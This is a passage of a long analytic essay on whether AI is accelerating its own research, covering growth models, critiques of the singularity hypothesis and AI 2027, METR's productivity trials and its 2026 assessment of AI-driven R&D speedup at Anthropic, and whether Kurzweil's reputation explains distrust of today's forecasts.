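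Hanson's model also shows how growth can accelerate without any feedback. When an economy has a small, fast-growing part and a large, slow-growing one, total growth speeds up as the fast part's share rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found this pattern in the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total could accelerate just because Anthropic's share was rising.

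David Roodman of Open Philanthropy preferred a single curve. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 with an equation much like the one above, adding random shocks with lasting effects. He estimated φ at about 1.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that long-run growth may be unstable and could also end in collapse.

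The early part of Roodman's data is weak. Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so economic historians estimate the population and multiply it by an assumed income close to subsistence. Most of his curve is therefore largely a population curve, like von Foerster's.

William Nordhaus, whose record of computing power agreed well with Kurzweil's, tested whether the economy was approaching a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the answer depends on whether buyers can replace other things with computing. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of spending, and its rapid growth increasingly drives the economy. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and the economy grows only about as fast as the things computers can't replace.

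Nordhaus derived seven tests from this model, and the data passed two. Capital was earning a rising share of income, and information technology was a rising share of capital. The data failed others, such as the test for accelerating productivity growth. Even the measures moving in the right direction would take about a century to reach the levels his model required. His data mostly predate the AI boom, so they can't show whether AI has since made computing a better substitute for human work.

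World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has recently grown by about 3 percent. This slowdown counts most against Roodman's curve. Output is now more than six times as large as in the mid-1960s, so with a φ of 1.55, growth should have risen from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Growth has also never come close to the almost 12 percent a year that Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time requires. But Hanson's model is harder to refute because it allows an old mode to slow before a new one begins. Nordhaus counted slow productivity growth as one of the failed tests.

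### Growth without an explosion

The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned whether even exponential progress would feel like an explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that a savings account paying 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. He argued that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold in recent decades but had changed life only gradually, because it is hard to turn computing power into better health or happiness.

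Felten's main evidence came from chess, where players' strength is measured in Elo points. A player 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of the time. The best programs had gained points at a nearly constant rate for over 30 years, although both computers and algorithms had improved exponentially. If AI design works the same way, with yearly improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would improve only three times as much each year as one with an intelligence of 10. Because it is already 100 times as intelligent, its percentage growth would be about 3 percent of the weaker machine's, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

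This argument depends on the scale. In the Elo formula, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so steady gains in points also mean exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much more useful work a better AI could do in designing its successor, which is what matters for Good's argument. Felten admitted that nobody could be sure designing machines was like chess, but his example still refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

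Thorstad (2024) made a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He granted that AI might reach human level but doubted that it could then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. Economists have found that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argued that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be harder regardless of who was looking for them.

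Moore's law was another of his examples. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers had to increase their research effort about 18-fold to keep it going. This is good evidence that ideas got harder to find, but the same figures can also support the view that progress speeds up further progress. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of effort. If chips doubled in power every two years, they went through 21.5 doublings, or about five for each doubling of effort. If the chips could have done the research themselves, each new generation would have added far more effort than the next one required.

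That condition is very uncertain, and most research yields much smaller gains. The study behind Thorstad's figure, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, implies that each doubling of research effort across the US economy raised productivity by only about a third of a doubling. At that rate, a feedback loop would soon fade.

Thorstad gave bottlenecks as another reason for doubt. If a computer can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better AI still needs chips, factories and electricity, which all take time to build. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, because exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, weather forecasting and other tasks. METR published such a measure ten months later, though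 its time horizons grow exponentially partly because of the units.

### When AI does the research

The strongest replies to Thorstad accept that ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled the period between AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In his model, AI takes over some of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which lets it take over more tasks sooner. The tasks that still need humans slow down progress until AI can do them too. Davidson's median estimate for the whole period was about three years.

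The calculation needs a fuller version of the φ equation:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is now the quality of AI software, and L is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does it, better software means more or better researchers. If L grows in proportion to A, then

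dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the original equation with φ equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles software quality. Davidson and Houlden, in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, call the return on research effort r, which equals λ/β.

When r is slightly above or below 1, the growth rate changes slowly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and φ is 1.1, and software has to become a thousand times better before its growth rate doubles. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and the growth rate halves over the same thousandfold improvement. Both would look close to exponential growth for a long time. Much of the speed in these scenarios therefore comes from the initial jump in research effort when AI replaces human researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research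 would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that progress could become extremely fast even without such a loop. They gave about even odds that AI-driven software research would accelerate itself. In their example of how it might fail, one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, and progress slows almost immediately.

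MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument relies on the number of AI researchers. Running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold, so the number of copies companies could run was growing 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. After allowing for duplicated work and for new ideas becoming harder to find, they calculated that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, where AI does not speed up improvements to its own software, research effort grows ten-million-fold once AI matches human researchers.

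The margin is so wide that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas probably wouldn't erase it alone. The weak point is the assumption that AI can replace human researchers. A million copies of a model that can't tell which experiments are worth running may add very little, and recent tests by METR and Epoch AI suggest that models are weakest at this kind of judgment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledged that drug trials and physics experiments would take time however many researchers were available, and they expected the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science.

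### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues, made the idea of acceleration widely known. To estimate when AI would surpass the best programmers, its forecasters extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. They gave substantial weight to a version where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They reasoned that each doubling in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires learning to plan and recover from mistakes.

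A 10 percent cut corresponds to a φ of about 1.15, so this is hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 months

and the horizon then becomes infinite, whatever its length at the start. The table shows how long two imaginary models would take to reach a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
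|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

The weaker model's horizon is 3,600 times shorter. It needs an extra four and a half years with steady doublings, but an extra ten months on the accelerating curve.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this insensitivity a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). If a forecast hardly changes when present-day AI is made thousands of times worse, its date comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also found that the curve fitted past horizons badly when extended backward, and that a graph the team had shown publicly did not match its actual model. The argument about skills is plausible, but it does not support 10 percent over other values. A 5 percent cut would double the total from 45 months to 90.

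Lifland and his colleagues corrected parts of the model in response. In December 2025 they released a new one that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Someone could check this assumption by looking inside an AI company.

### Measuring the help researchers get

Early measurements gave little sign of a feedback loop. A trial by METR (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 percent of their time. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward the programmers still believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

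The result applied to early-2025 tools and to programmers who knew their code so well that AI could add little. In a follow-up with more programmers and newer models, METR (2026) found signs of a speedup. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no effect. The follow-up probably understated the benefit, because many programmers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and those who did often held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

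The first trial still matters because it showed how badly people can judge their own speed. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and said it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

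Counting code has a different problem, because the amount of code can grow faster than useful output. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, modeled what happens when coding gets much faster but the rest of a researcher's work does not. If a researcher spent half the day coding and the other half on essential work, even instant coding could only double their useful output. This is the bottleneck Thorstad describes, applied to a single job. A company whose programmers produce several times as much code may have found ways around the bottleneck, or the extra code may matter less.

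### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR addressed the question much more directly in the autumn of 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. They measured how much faster the models improved, rather than how much faster people worked. For this they used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased Anthropic models.

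According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

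METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

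Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research would be dangerous, but it means the public has to trust METR on the most important point. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

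The figure of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. In August Anthropic reported that the speedup was below two. From the private version of the same report, METR calculated a figure of 1.97, with a margin of error too wide to distinguish it from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

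Anthropic's position changed across successive versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this on its observations of current models, and the prospectus does not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Acting on a forecast is reasonable for a safety rule, since benchmark scores show only the results of research already done, but an unpublished forecast adds little evidence that a feedback loop exists.

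### A loop or a one-time gain?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the doubling implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

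Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computers on which to run experiments. If the two matter equally, then

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor · experiment compute)

and tripling progress with the same computers takes nine times the labor. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra put the range at four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12, which is close, though METR's first trial gives reason to distrust such reports. If the gain keeps growing as the models improve, she wrote, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

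Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questioned the assumption about computers. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute both triple, progress triples without the ninefold gain in labor. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50 percent. In a model that gives labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, labor would account for 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or roughly 44 percent of the total.

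This affects how long the acceleration could last. A loop that runs entirely through software can speed up without new chips, but one that needs ever more experiments is limited by how fast companies can buy computers. Tadepalli saw this as an argument for regulating the computing that companies use for research.

A single year of faster progress also can't show whether the gain will last. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and the multiplier then stays at ten, while the human workforce keeps growing as before. Let λ and β both be 0.5, and suppose algorithms had been improving threefold a year. The pace of algorithmic progress immediately jumps to 3.2 times its old value, but ideas also start getting harder to find more quickly. The pace falls to 1.7 times its old value after one year and 1.3 times after two. It averages 2.2 times over the first year, so an outsider who saw only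 that average could mistake a fading jump for a lasting acceleration.

Changes in how developers train models are also evidence of a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed part of the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. Developers who spend 1 percent of their compute on a promising method can increase that amount 50-fold just by moving half of their compute to it, but only once. The post therefore forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI found both a jump in ability when reasoning models appeared and the steeper trend since then, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

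Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. He argued that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. Those models are the best public evidence for a lasting change. Mowshowitz also noted that the result was several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On this point Lifland and his colleagues had been closer before they revised their model.

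AI is therefore probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic substantially, and the gain has lasted longer than a single new training method would easily explain. But this doesn't yet show that the pace of improvement keeps rising, as it would in a self-sustaining loop. Showing that would require Anthropic's models to improve faster in 2027 than in 2026 without a matching increase in the growth of its computing for training or experiments.

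## Whether Kurzweil's reputation explains distrust of today's graphs

By 2012 Theodore Modis had accused Kurzweil of pseudo-science, and AI risk researchers were starting to avoid the word "Singularity" so that people wouldn't associate them with him. Even so, some critics describe today's warnings about AI as a continuation of Kurzweil's beliefs. Better measurements may not persuade people if his reputation is the main reason they distrust newer graphs, but researchers can fix at least some of the faults in the data or reasoning if those are the cause.

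### Shared people, money and hopes

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for seven overlapping ideologies. They believe these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
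| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespans can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | Accelerating technology will soon produce superhuman machines |
| Cosmism | People and their artificial descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should use this to make AI turn out well |
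| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening now |

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains the paper section by section and lists Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together as the main singularitarians.

Part of the argument is about personal and financial ties. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, got an investment from Thiel after the Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, $500 million of it from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. Some of the people who draw the graphs belong to the same network. Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million, published the forecasts by Cotra,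 Roodman and Davidson. Cotra now works at METR.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres said that people who want to speed up AI and people who expect it to kill everyone hope for much the same future, with digital minds, greatly increased intelligence and the colonization of space. According to Torres, they disagree mainly about how likely AI is to destroy humanity first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper by Gebru's research institute, traces the desire for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and says the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

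These connections are good reasons to check the graphs carefully, because a funder can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publicize. But a shared funder does not change how long a programmer took to finish a task, and METR's critics have reanalyzed its data without sharing its beliefs.

The TESCREAL label also groups together people who disagree about the curves. Kurzweil used the trend in computing power to predict when AI would arrive, a method Yudkowsky came to reject. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. We may be able to infer something from it about a person's hopes for the distant future, but not whether that person trusts a particular graph.

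### Shared exponentials

The science writer Adam Becker argues in "Machines of Loving Grace," the second chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, that exponential growth always ends, even when new methods have kept it going for a long time.

Becker's best example is the highest speed people have traveled at. By 1830 steam trains could match a galloping horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Cars, airplanes and rockets then took over from one another, much as Kurzweil's paradigms did in computing. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour. Top speed had doubled about nine and a half times in 139 years, or about once every 15 years. If the trend had continued, people would have been traveling at about 330,000 miles an hour by 2024, but nobody had beaten the Apollo 10 record when Becker wrote. Going much faster would have taken enormous resources, and nobody invented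 a technology that made it easier.

This is a better counterexample than rabbits running out of grass because it shows that a long succession of new methods can stop, though not when the next such succession will. Becker is right that every physical exponential must end, but we can't use his rule to predict whether METR's trend will last for the next few doublings.

Becker also objects that Kurzweil treats technology as inevitable. He writes that "Moore's law isn't a law of nature; it was a decision", because executives in the computer industry planned and paid for it. The growth in training compute also depends on companies' decisions to spend. Anyone who extrapolates that growth is predicting what companies will decide, and the companies or governments could decide otherwise.

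Becker ends the chapter by presenting Yudkowsky and his followers as Kurzweil's intellectual successors, who fear that something terrible is approaching "with exponential speed". That description fits Yudkowsky at 17, in 1996, better than it fits him after he rejected hardware forecasts. Becker does not examine the newer graphs of training compute or time horizons in the chapter.

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a broader attack in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a conference paper he reposted online in February 2026. He traces the idea of runaway AI from Good through Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, then criticizes Bostrom and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He argues that the appeal of superintelligence has merged with "extrapolations of computer technologies’ processing volume and speed". He writes that one could usually replace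 "superintelligence" in such stories with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning.

Grba also points out that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their predictions against. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives a date for superintelligence, but a much smaller one for forecasts of time horizons, because METR can compare every new model with the trend.

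His history defines the Singularity as a benevolent merging of people and machines, which fits Kurzweil, but also attributes the idea to Vinge, who thought human extinction was possible. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) separates the thinkers more carefully, describing how Kurzweil popularized the idea of superintelligent machines and Bostrom then made the intelligence explosion respectable as a threat. Bostrom had deliberately left out the curve-fitting, so the idea gained respect partly because it no longer relied on the charts that had made it famous.

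### What put people off

In a LessWrong discussion of *The Singularity Is Near*, one reader said that Kurzweil's books and public persona were largely why they had not taken the subject seriously for a long time. A calmer presentation on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote, changed this reader's mind. Another reader had found the Singularity on a list of pseudosciences. The article about it was full of exponential graphs and quotations from Kurzweil, so this reader dismissed the idea, despite already believing that AI was possible and would have profound effects. The AI researcher who responded to the Singularity Institute's summary of its mission by criticizing Kurzweil's curves is a similar case.

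Kurzweil's reputation therefore put some people off, but these stories can't show how many. Both LessWrong readers eventually became interested, and anyone who had lost interest for good would probably not have been on the forum to say so.

Kurzweil also won people over. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his views around 2001 on when AGI would arrive, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 at the invitation of its cofounder Larry Page. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom Becker quotes, considers Kurzweil's extended version of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed". People like these might find a new graph more convincing if it resembles Kurzweil's chart.

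Gebru's distrust seems to have started with an argument that doesn't need a growth curve. In a 2023 Truthdig conversation, she recalled an acquaintance telling her more than ten years earlier that AI was the most important problem to work on. So many people could live in the future, the acquaintance reasoned, that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine killing everyone mattered enormously. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and she said that AI researchers used to laugh at such ideas. She decided to write about them after people who held them began funding much of the field, which she felt was preventing her from doing her own work.

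More recent scandals may also explain some of the distrust. Grba devotes more attention to Bankman-Fried, who received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024, than to any of Kurzweil's forecasts. Someone who first heard of AI risk through that case could distrust METR's graph without having seen one of Kurzweil's.

AI researchers also had a record of broken promises long before Kurzweil published his charts. The organizers of the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name expected that ten people could, in two months, make a significant advance toward machines that use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Decades of such optimism gave people good reason to doubt any new forecast.

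People may also distrust exponential forecasts because they sound absurd. In early 2020, when the United States had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, Becker saw a graph on Twitter that projected hundreds of thousands by the end of March. He looked for a mistake and couldn't find one, but still found the forecast hard to believe. It turned out to be right. He tells this story to explain why readers shouldn't just laugh at Kurzweil, but it also shows that people can doubt an exponential graph for reasons that have nothing to do with Kurzweil.

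No published survey or systematic set of interviews appears to measure how much Kurzweil's reputation affects trust in today's graphs. Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when respondents expect human-level AI, not why they distrust other people's forecasts.

A simple experiment could measure part of the effect by showing METR's graph to three randomly assigned groups. One group would see only the graph, another would also read about Kurzweil's failed hardware forecast, and the third would instead read about the 1960 forecast of an infinite population. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in trust from 50 percent to 40 percent. If both stories reduced trust equally, the problem would be extrapolation in general, not Kurzweil. However, the experiment would measure only the effect of reminding people about him, not the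 effect of beliefs they had held for years.

### Who criticizes the graphs, and on what grounds

Published criticism offers weaker evidence. If Kurzweil's reputation were the main problem, critics of the new graphs would probably mention him. Nathan Witkin does not mention him in his attack on METR's tasks and timings, and neither does Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his May 2026 response to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus objected that a 50 percent success rate is little evidence of whether anyone can rely on a model, and that the model couldn't do many of METR's tasks with 95 percent reliability. He added that the graph covers only software and doesn't show what caused the improvement. He thought much of it came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, not from making the models larger.

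Marcus also made a testable prediction that Mythos would complete less than 20 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid online work. None of these points depends on Kurzweil's charts.

| Critic | Main target | Role of Kurzweil or singularitarianism | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | The race to build AGI | Central | Its aims come from eugenics, and nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything |
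| Becker | Kurzweil's forecasts and hopes | Central | Exponential growth ends, and brains may not work like computers |
| Grba | Existential risk studies | Part of the history | Vague terms and speculation without evidence |
| Thorstad | The intelligence explosion | A brief mention | Good ideas become harder to find |
| Witkin | METR's graph | None | Unrealistic tasks and unreliable human timings |
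| Marcus | METR's graph | None | A low standard of success, and only on software |

The critics who write most about Kurzweil focus on beliefs and motives and don't analyze METR's data. Gebru and Torres's paper could not have done so, because it came out nearly a year before METR's first study. The two critics who do analyze METR's graph argue entirely from its method. Thorstad falls between these two groups. He cites Modis on how rapid growth can level off, but mentions Kurzweil only as one of the writers who brought the Singularity to public attention.

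Six critics are not a representative sample, and people can be influenced by a reputation without mentioning it. Witkin suspects that experts accept METR's graph because it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative", but he doesn't say where that narrative came from. Still, readers can check each of his objections to the timings without knowing the narrative's history.

If a survey found that people who distrust Kurzweil also distrust METR, that would not show that one attitude caused the other, because someone who generally dislikes extrapolation would reject both sets of graphs. Lanier's objection to Kurzweil's charts, which he illustrated with dinosaurs, is the same one Marcus makes to today's forecasts with his example of a trillion-pound baby.

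### How much a bad record should count

A graph can be accurate even if the idea for it came from someone whose forecasts failed. If Kurzweil turned out to have misdated half of his 49 machines, METR's measurements would not change. But the record of similar forecasts is evidence about a new one, especially when people have no better way to judge it.

In October 2025, Torres used several of Yudkowsky's failed predictions against him in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Yudkowsky had expected the Singularity in 2021 and then in 2025. He had also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 and that his own team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

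That record is a good reason to give little weight to Yudkowsky's dates. It matters less for the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that Torres was reviewing, because that argument does not depend on when someone builds a superintelligence. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doesn't think one is close.

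Torres's policy differs less from Yudkowsky and Soares's than the tone of the review suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop development until people know how to control a superintelligence. Torres doubts anyone ever could, and wants a permanent ban. Torres attacks them mainly for wanting to eventually replace humanity with digital beings, and quotes a 2024 report from their institute: "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres therefore distrusts the movement that warns about AI, but still believes in much of the danger.

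A forecaster's reputation should matter less as results come in. Suppose one reader thinks there is an even chance that a new forecasting method is sound, while another, who remembers Kurzweil, thinks the chance is one in three. If a sound method makes a correct forecast 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 20 percent, each correct forecast multiplies both readers' odds that the method is sound by four.

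| Correct forecasts so far | Reader with no view of Kurzweil | Reader who distrusts Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 94% | 89% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

After three successes the two readers almost agree. Failures would bring them together too, with both concluding that the method was unsound.

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's first trend line predicted, which counts against using the line for precise dates. But a reader who expected METR to repeat Kurzweil's mistake would have expected the line to be too high, as his forecasts of computing power were.

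The record of earlier forecasters matters most for claims that nobody can test yet. Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that an initially very unlikely idea needs strong support before anyone should believe it. He applies this standard to the claim that AI will quickly surpass human intelligence by as much as people surpass mice. The standard is reasonable for that claim, but it would be much too demanding for a forecast that time horizons will double again in the next few months, because they have already doubled many times.

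### Which of Kurzweil's faults remain

Forecasters have corrected several of Kurzweil's mistakes. He gave the dates 2029 and 2045 without margins of error, whereas Cotra gave a range of probabilities and METR publishes confidence intervals. He chose his milestones when he already knew which inventions had mattered. METR instead gives old and new models the same tasks and scores them by fixed rules. Kurzweil also graded many of his own predictions, often by interpreting vague words generously. A forecast that a model's time horizon will pass 24 hours by a certain date is much harder to interpret generously.

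Outsiders can also check more of the work behind today's graphs. Modis found errors in Kurzweil's endnotes only because Modis had collected the original data. METR has published enough for statisticians and amateur researchers to refit its curve and test its assumptions.

Today's graphs repeat other faults of Kurzweil's. Aschenbrenner labels a chart of computing with school ages, as Kurzweil did with animal brains, which makes it look like a chart of ability. The *AI 2027* team chose how sharply its curve bends partly because an argument about skills seemed plausible, much as Kurzweil preferred the equation that looked like his chart. Many people still treat a benchmark score as if it measured what AI can do in ordinary work.

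Readers can't look up the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so they have to rely more on the reputation of the people who saw it. Kurzweil didn't have this problem because he used the prices and speeds of well-known machines, which anyone could look up.

### 2029 and "singularity" become respectable

Kurzweil's most famous date, 2029, no longer sounds eccentric. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

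Legg uses a lower standard for his main forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that "minimal AGI" would handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In November 2026, Legg raised his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

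Kurzweil predicts an AI in 2029 that can do everything any human being can do. That is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, and Legg's timetable puts full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis's forecast is therefore nearer to Kurzweil's than Legg's is, even though Legg's date for minimal AGI is earlier.

The agreement is also not independent confirmation, because Legg took much of his original reasoning from Kurzweil, and he and Hassabis founded the same company, which benefits when people expect AGI soon. But their forecasts do affect the argument about reputation. If people had distrusted the new graphs mainly because 2029 sounded ridiculous, their distrust should have faded as leading researchers adopted similar dates, but Witkin and Marcus still found plenty to criticize in 2026.

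The word "singularity" has also come back, about a decade after the Singularity Institute and Bostrom stopped using it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". Vinge had used the word for a point beyond which people could not foresee the future, but Altman used it for a series of changes that people would get used to one at a time, and he predicted some of them. A company that wanted to avoid comparisons with Kurzweil would probably not have chosen that title.

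### Accepting the curve but not the conclusion

Some researchers accept that AI is improving quickly but disagree about what will follow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

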